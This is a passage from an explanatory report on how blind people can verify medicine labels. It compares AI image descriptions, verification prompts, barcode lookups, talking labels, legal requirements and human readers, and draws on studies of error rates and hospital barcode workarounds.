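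*Beyond Being Accurate* describes ImageExplorer, a system that lets blind people explore an image by touch in several layers. Participants were more sceptical of AI errors when using it than when reading captions. This is useful for checking a scene in which the objects don't fit together, but touching "200 mg" on a screen doesn't reveal whether the bottle is labelled "100 mg".

### Hearing several descriptions at once

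Blind people already compare apps. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) describes a tool that does this for them. The tool sent each photo three times to each of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another model broke the nine descriptions into separate facts and grouped those about the same thing. The tool then produced a description that included the alternatives, such as "red, pink, or magenta", and a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed.

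Fifteen blind people tried to find unreliable claims about nine difficult images, including a photo of a medicine bottle. Unreliable claims included false statements, guesses that the image could not confirm, and matters of opinion. Participants heard a single description for three images, had a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and had the combined description and summary for the other three. They had up to four minutes per image.

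| Result | Single description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Guesses correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| All claims flagged, including opinions and irrelevant comments | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description. The lower ratings show that they trusted the models less, and the flags suggest that their doubts were also more often correct. When opinions and irrelevant comments are excluded, 18 of 23 flags (78%) were correct with a single description and 91 of 104 (88%) with the combined version.

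The 4.9 figure overstates how much better people became at finding errors, because nine descriptions usually contain more false claims to find than one. The study doesn't give the share of errors participants caught. Participants also knew they were looking for errors, whereas most people listening to a label while getting ready for bed aren't checking for them.

When people saw only one description of an image, they relied on weak clues. More than half of their flags came from a lack of detail. One participant considered the description of a chart very reliable because it had no phrases such as "perhaps", but the chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors. When people saw several descriptions, nearly all their flags came from inconsistencies between them.

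Comparing descriptions from several models catches errors only when the descriptions differ. One participant felt "pretty secure" about anything that all the models agreed on. If all nine descriptions had given the same wrong strength, the summary would have listed it under "Agreements". Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the models agreed on an error. People could also reject true details that only some models mentioned, as one participant did with a correct statement about Romania on a map.

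A disagreement about one detail sometimes helps a person judge another. When the models disagreed about the shape of the medicine bottle, one participant said he could settle it by holding the bottle, and would then be suspicious of the model that got the shape wrong. This is a clever use of touch, but a model that gets the shape right can still misread the medicine's strength.

The length of the tool's output would be a problem in daily use. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list of nine descriptions too much to process because they had to remember each one while listening to the next. Eleven liked the summary best. For a medicine label, an app could shorten the summary to one sentence: "Two readings give 10 milligrams and one gives 100." The app should use ordinary code to compare the numbers, because asking another model to write the summary adds another chance of a misreading.

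### Which prompts add information

When a blind user presses "OK" to confirm what a bottle's label says, the developer gets a record that she accepted responsibility, but she learns nothing new about the label. If she can't check it without sight, the developer is asking her to vouch for something she can't know.

A general reminder also adds nothing by itself. It may prompt a useful check, but specific instructions are more likely to. In a simulation that ISMP describes, nurses with a checklist caught 15% of errors in which the medicine was for a different patient, and 80% when the checklist included a prompt to verify the patient's identity. An instruction such as "Find the bottle with the rubber band on it" could help a blind user who marks her medicines, whereas "Please verify" leaves her to think of a method.

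Asking the user for the expected value first adds her own knowledge to the check, if she has any. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a medicine's strength and the assistant misreads 20 of the labels. If 600 people remember a strength, 12 of the misreadings should fall among them, and nearly all 12 will conflict with what they remember. If 5% of the 600 remember wrongly, about 29 correct readings will also conflict. The other eight misreadings reach people who don't remember a strength, so the question can't catch them.

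Some of the 29 extra conflicts are still useful. Even when the assistant has read the label correctly, a person who has forgotten that her doctor changed the prescription may be about to take the wrong dose, and the conflict gives her a reason to check.

The assistant should ask the user what strength she expects before it gives its reading, accept "I don't know" without pressing her to guess, and keep her answer from the model until the model has read the label. If the model sees her answer first, it may repeat the number she expects, and their agreement would not be evidence that the reading is correct. Asking every time would be tiresome, so the app could ask only about pharmacy labels and remember strengths she has already confirmed with a pharmacist.

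A second photo or a second model adds information to the extent that it can be wrong for different reasons than the first. A developer who wants both could have the user turn the bottle and take a new picture, then have another company's model read it. That model should receive only the new photo, because including the first answer could bias its reading, just as hearing "5 units" can bias a nurse's.

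None of these checks can settle a disagreement by itself. If the woman expects 5 mg and the phone reads 10 mg, she knows something is wrong but not which number is right. If the assistant only asks her to check, she may pick the number that sounds likelier. The assistant therefore has to offer her a source that doesn't depend on its reading of the print, such as the barcode or a person who can see the bottle.

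## Replacing the AI reading with barcodes, talking labels and people

With a barcode, a talking label or a sighted person's help, the woman with the two bottles can find out what she is holding without an AI reading the print. Safety engineers generally prefer this kind of change to a warning, because it removes the step that can go wrong.

### Remove the hazard, then guard, then warn

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, lists three kinds of protection in order of preference. A safe design, such as a connector that won't fit the wrong part, comes first. Protective measures such as guards and alerts come second, and warnings and training come last. FDA explains that warnings and training rank last because users have to remember the information, may not have it to hand, and forget what they learned in training. Any one measure may work only partly,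 so a manufacturer may need several.

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks five levels of workplace controls in a similar order. Employers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then try to replace it with something less dangerous, and rely on protective equipment last.

ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness* applies the same thinking to medicines. It puts barcode scanning and equipment that physically prevents an error in its top group, and independent double checks, alerts and reminders in the middle. Rules, training and advice to "be more careful" are at the bottom, partly because people often break rules.

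On this scale, a usage restriction belongs at the bottom and a verification prompt in the middle. A task-specific refusal is weaker than a physical barrier such as a connector that doesn't fit, because the connector stops the wrong drug from reaching the patient, while a refusal blocks one source of information and leaves the woman with the tablets still in her hand. A refusal should rank high only if the assistant also offers her something safer.

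Some of the best replacements need no software. In *Assistive technology use in domestic activities by people who are blind* (2023), one participant stuck raised "bump dots" on medicines to tell daytime ones from nighttime ones, and another sorted tablets into pill boxes. Neither has to read a label before each dose. However, someone has to read the label correctly when attaching the dot or filling the box, and a misreading then could cause a week of wrong doses. The safest time to mark a bottle is at the pharmacy counter, while the pharmacist can still confirm what is in it.

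### How a product code identifies a medicine

A barcode on a packaged medicine stores a number that stands for one product. In the United States, this number usually includes the ten-digit National Drug Code. One part of the code identifies the company, another identifies the drug, its strength and its form, and the third identifies the pack size. An ordinary shop barcode puts a 3 before these ten digits and a check digit after them.

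The check digit exposes scanning errors. The software multiplies the digits alternately by 3 and 1, starting with 3, and adds the results. Every valid code gives a multiple of 10. The invented code 312345678906, for example, gives 100. If a scanner reads the first 1 as a 7, the total becomes 106 and the software rejects the code. Any single wrong digit breaks the rule. The print on a bottle has no such protection, so "10 mg" misread as "100 mg" still looks like a valid strength.

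An assistant could use the code in four steps:

1. Ordinary decoding software, not the vision-language model, turns the bars into digits.
2. The software tests the check digit and asks for another scan if it fails.
3. The assistant looks the number up in a database of medicines.
4. It reads out the name, strength and form from the database entry, word for word, and tells the user that they come from the barcode.

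The first step matters because a vision-language model asked to copy the digits could guess at a smudged one. The fourth step matters because a model that rewords the entry could introduce the same errors as one that rewords a label.

A lookup can also supply facts that the label leaves out. Veroniiiica, a website by a writer with low vision, recommends searching for a drug's code in DailyMed, a US government database that lists ingredients. The writer is allergic to an inactive ingredient found in several medicines. Microsoft's Seeing AI reads out dosing instructions when a user scans the barcode of certain over-the-counter products, including Advil and Voltaren.

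A product code contains no information about the patient. It can identify a box of 10 mg methotrexate tablets, but it can't show that the patient takes two every Monday. An ordinary barcode also omits the expiry date, although the small square codes on most prescription packs in the United States and the European Union include it. Because the code identifies only the box, if someone has moved folic acid tablets into an empty methotrexate box, the lookup will still return methotrexate.

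The main problem with barcode lookup for the woman with the two bottles is that American pharmacists usually count tablets from a large container into a plain bottle that lacks the manufacturer's barcode. Any barcode on the pharmacy's label typically encodes a prescription number that only the pharmacy's computer can interpret. Barcode lookup therefore works best for over-the-counter products and in countries where pharmacists hand over the manufacturer's box.

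### What barcodes achieved in hospitals

In a hospital, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the medicine. The computer compares both with the doctor's order and alerts the nurse if they don't match. Poon and colleagues observed 14,041 doses at a US hospital as it introduced such a system (*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, 2010).

| Type of error | Without barcodes | With barcodes |
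|---|---|---|
| Giving a medicine wrongly, apart from its timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Errors of that kind that could have harmed the patient | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Copying an order wrongly into the medication record | 6.1% | 0% |

Errors in giving medicines fell by 41%, while copying errors disappeared, probably because electronic orders removed the need to copy anything, whereas nurses still had to scan. The difference illustrates why removing a step works better than checking it. The study compared wards before and after the change and did not assign them at random, so other improvements may have helped. The hospital also introduced electronic records together with the scanners, so the study can't isolate the effect of scanning.

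Later results vary a good deal. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) summarises four systematic reviews, based mostly on American hospitals. The reviews suggest that scanning may reduce errors in the drug, dose, patient or route but has little effect on timing errors.

One explanation for the variation is that staff don't always scan as intended. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five hospitals and identified 15 kinds of workaround. Nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband codes on doorjambs, carts and their own belt rings. Some scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet in a dose, which would miss a packet of a different strength. Others removed the tablets and scanned the empty packets.

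Nurses often had practical reasons for working around the barcode system. Koppel and colleagues list 31 causes, including crinkled barcodes, failing batteries and wristbands that patients had chewed. In one case, the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets, but the scanner accepted only the code for a single 40 mg tablet. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded.

Direct observation gives a much higher figure because it also counts shortcuts that leave no trace in the computer. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) covers 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses used at least one workaround for 62.7% of 5,793 doses, and the most common type included not scanning at all. The odds of a workaround were more than five times as high on wards with at least six patients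 per nurse. An earlier analysis of the same project, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), linked workarounds to medication errors.

A blind person at home scans medicines for fewer people, but each scan is harder because she has to find a small code on a box she can't see. If that takes a minute and photographing the front takes five seconds, she will probably photograph the front. An assistant can avoid this by automatically looking for a barcode in every photo and using sounds to guide the user towards one.

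Home lookups would also lack the doctor's order, which the hospital computer uses to detect a wrong dose. An app could save the codes of the user's usual medicines and warn her about an unfamiliar one. But as Mahmoud and colleagues note, the same drug from another manufacturer may have a different code. So the app should compare the drug, strength and form listed in the database, or a routine change of supplier would set off a false alarm.

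Even with these limits, barcodes have better evidence from real use than AI recognition does. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* (Sai Sachin and Karthikeyan, 2026) reviewed 91 studies of AI systems that recognise medicines and found that clinical testing and trials in everyday use remain limited.

### Talking, large-print and braille labels

A talking label can provide prescription details that a product code leaves out. The pharmacist sticks a radio tag to the bottom of the bottle, and a phone or small reader uses the tag to get the details and read them aloud in a synthetic voice. The user doesn't have to frame a photo or find the print. One participant in the 2023 interviews said the app for ScripTalk, the best-known system, "reads everything written on it".

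According to AARP's *Talking Labels Aid the Blind with Prescriptions*, ScripTalk is available at many American pharmacy chains. CVS has a similar system, Spoken Rx, which works when the user holds the bottle within four inches of a phone. Both are free, but patients have to enrol. Walgreens offers a device that attaches to the bottle and plays a message of up to 30 seconds recorded by the pharmacist.

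Blur, glare and a curved surface can't make a talking label read 10 mg as 100 mg. The label can still be wrong if a pharmacist attaches the tag to the wrong bottle or the prescription on the pharmacy's computer contains a mistake.

A QR code can do a similar job more cheaply. It can contain the label's text, which works without an internet connection, or link to a web page, which the company can correct after selling the product. Software can reconstruct a damaged portion of the code, from about 7% to 30% depending on the error-correction level its maker chose. However, the user has to get the code in front of the camera, and a manufacturer's code, like a barcode, doesn't include her own dose.

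Over-the-counter products are the main gap, because pharmacies generally tag only prescriptions. A customer can buy blank tags, or a device such as the PenFriend, which costs around $150, and record her own labels. But if she records wording that an AI misread, the label will repeat the error every time she plays it, so she should have a person read the packet before she records the label.

The simulation by Latham and colleagues showed that large print helps people who have enough sight to read it. Braille lets a person identify a package by touch, without a phone or battery, but many people who lose their sight late in life never learn to read it.

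The evidence for talking labels mostly shows that people use and like them, which doesn't establish that the labels prevent errors or missed doses. A trial could test this by randomly assigning blind patients talking labels or their usual ones, then counting the tablets left after three months and asking each patient to pick out a particular medicine.

### What the law requires

US federal law largely lets pharmacies decide how to make prescription labels accessible. A 2012 law called for best practices on giving blind people independent access to the labels, but pharmacies don't have to follow them. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires pharmacies to communicate effectively with disabled customers but doesn't specify a label format. Some states go further. Oregon, for example, requires pharmacies to make devices that read labels aloud available to people who need them.

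AARP reports that more than four years after the 2012 law, the US Government Accountability Office found that fewer than 1% of prescriptions had any kind of accessible label. The figure is old and most customers don't need such a label, but it suggests that an assistant can't rely on the bottle having a tag.

EU law requires the medicine's name in braille on the packaging, usually with the strength if the product comes in more than one. The manufacturer must also make the leaflet available in formats for blind people when patients' organisations ask. The United Kingdom has kept the braille requirement. These rules don't require the patient's own dose to be in braille, and the pharmacist's sticker can cover the dots. In Great Britain, pharmacies must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people under the Equality Act, which may include a large-print label.

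### Volunteers, interpreters and pharmacists

A person can deal with problems that a barcode or tag can't. They can ask the user to turn the bottle, notice that a sticker covers part of the directions, or say when they can't read a digit. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), one user of a text-reading app recalled sighted people pointing out problems she had missed.

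The three kinds of helper have different information.

| Helper | Can see the bottle | Knows the prescription | Privacy | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be My Eyes volunteer | Yes | No | A stranger sees the label, and the company records the call | Until a volunteer answers |
| Aira interpreter | Yes | Only if it is in the user's file | The interpreter has signed a confidentiality agreement, but Aira records most sessions | Typically 30 seconds or less |
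| Pharmacist by phone | No | Yes | The pharmacy already knows what she takes | Until the pharmacy opens |

Be My Eyes gives mixed messages about volunteers. In AARP's article, a Be My Eyes executive said that millions of them were "ready to read a label any time you need it", then warned against having strangers help people manage prescriptions. The company's 2026 terms have the same conflict, since they recommend human review but rule out medical use. They also advise users not to share health information, yet a pharmacy label usually shows the patient's name as well as the drug. By starting a call, the user gives the company a permanent licence to use the recording in connection with its services.

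Veroniiiica is happy to have volunteers read over-the-counter packets but uses a text-recognition app for prescriptions, because volunteers don't have to follow medical privacy laws. This protects her privacy, but it leaves software to read the labels where a mistake is likely to be most dangerous.

Aira offers to read prescriptions, and it reports that 54% of respondents to its 2024 customer survey used the service for product labels and prescriptions. The company trains its interpreters and says that fewer than 5% of applicants complete the process. Interpreters can also help with a loose tablet, which no label can identify, by enlarging a photo to find the marking and looking it up. According to AARP's article, Aira offers five free minutes a day and paid plans for longer calls.

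Aira's *Our Terms of Service* (2021) highlights safety rules for travel rather than medicines. An interpreter may tell a user the colour of a traffic light but not whether it is safe to cross. Be My Eyes could resolve much of its own conflict with a similar rule that lets volunteers read a label aloud but not advise anyone what to take.

Human readers make mistakes too, and measured error rates for people reading medicine labels by video are hard to find. Aira doesn't guarantee that its information is accurate. A developer who plans to send users to human readers should test those readers on the same mock labels as the AI and require the same number of readings without a mistake. The human should read the label before hearing the AI's answer, as with nurses' double checks.

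A pharmacist on the phone can explain how the woman should take her methotrexate, and a volunteer can tell which bottle is in her hand, but neither can do both. A video call to a pharmacy would solve this, and AARP describes a service that let Be My Eyes users make such calls to a specialist pharmacy.

### Where to send each question about the methotrexate bottle

The table below applies these options to the pharmacy-filled bottle of weekly methotrexate. Most of the table's questions come from the earlier analysis of what a misreading could do.

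| Question | First choice | If that isn't available |
|---|---|---|
| Which bottle is this? | Talking label | Interpreter or volunteer on video |
| What strength? | Talking label | Interpreter or volunteer on video |
| How many tablets? | Talking label, or the pharmacist if the doctor has changed the dose | Pharmacist, once someone has identified the bottle |
| How often? | Talking label | Pharmacist, once someone has identified the bottle |
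| Any warnings? | Database lookup, using the drug name or code from the talking label | Pharmacist |
| When does it expire? | AI, word for word | Interpreter or volunteer on video |
| What is the pharmacy's phone number? | AI, word for word | Interpreter or volunteer on video |

If the tablets came in the manufacturer's box, a barcode lookup could answer the first two questions, and a square code could give the expiry date. The AI could reasonably read the phone number, because if it misread a digit, she would reach a stranger and notice the mistake before taking any tablets.

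Both bottles need talking labels. If only the methotrexate has one, the woman may learn to assume that the silent bottle is folic acid. If that label then falls off or stops working, she would take methotrexate believing it is folic acid.

A general assistant often can't read a pharmacy's tags, because systems such as Spoken Rx work through the pharmacy's app. It can still ask whether the bottle has a talking label and, if so, open that app. If the bottle has no tag and nobody answers a call, the assistant could read a sharp photo word for word, give the strength digit by digit, and tell her that no other source has confirmed the reading.

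How much she should rely on that reading depends partly on whether the dose can wait. A weekly methotrexate tablet can usually wait until the pharmacy opens in the morning. Someone holding two insulin pens before a meal may have only a few minutes, so her pens need to have tags or tactile marks on them already.
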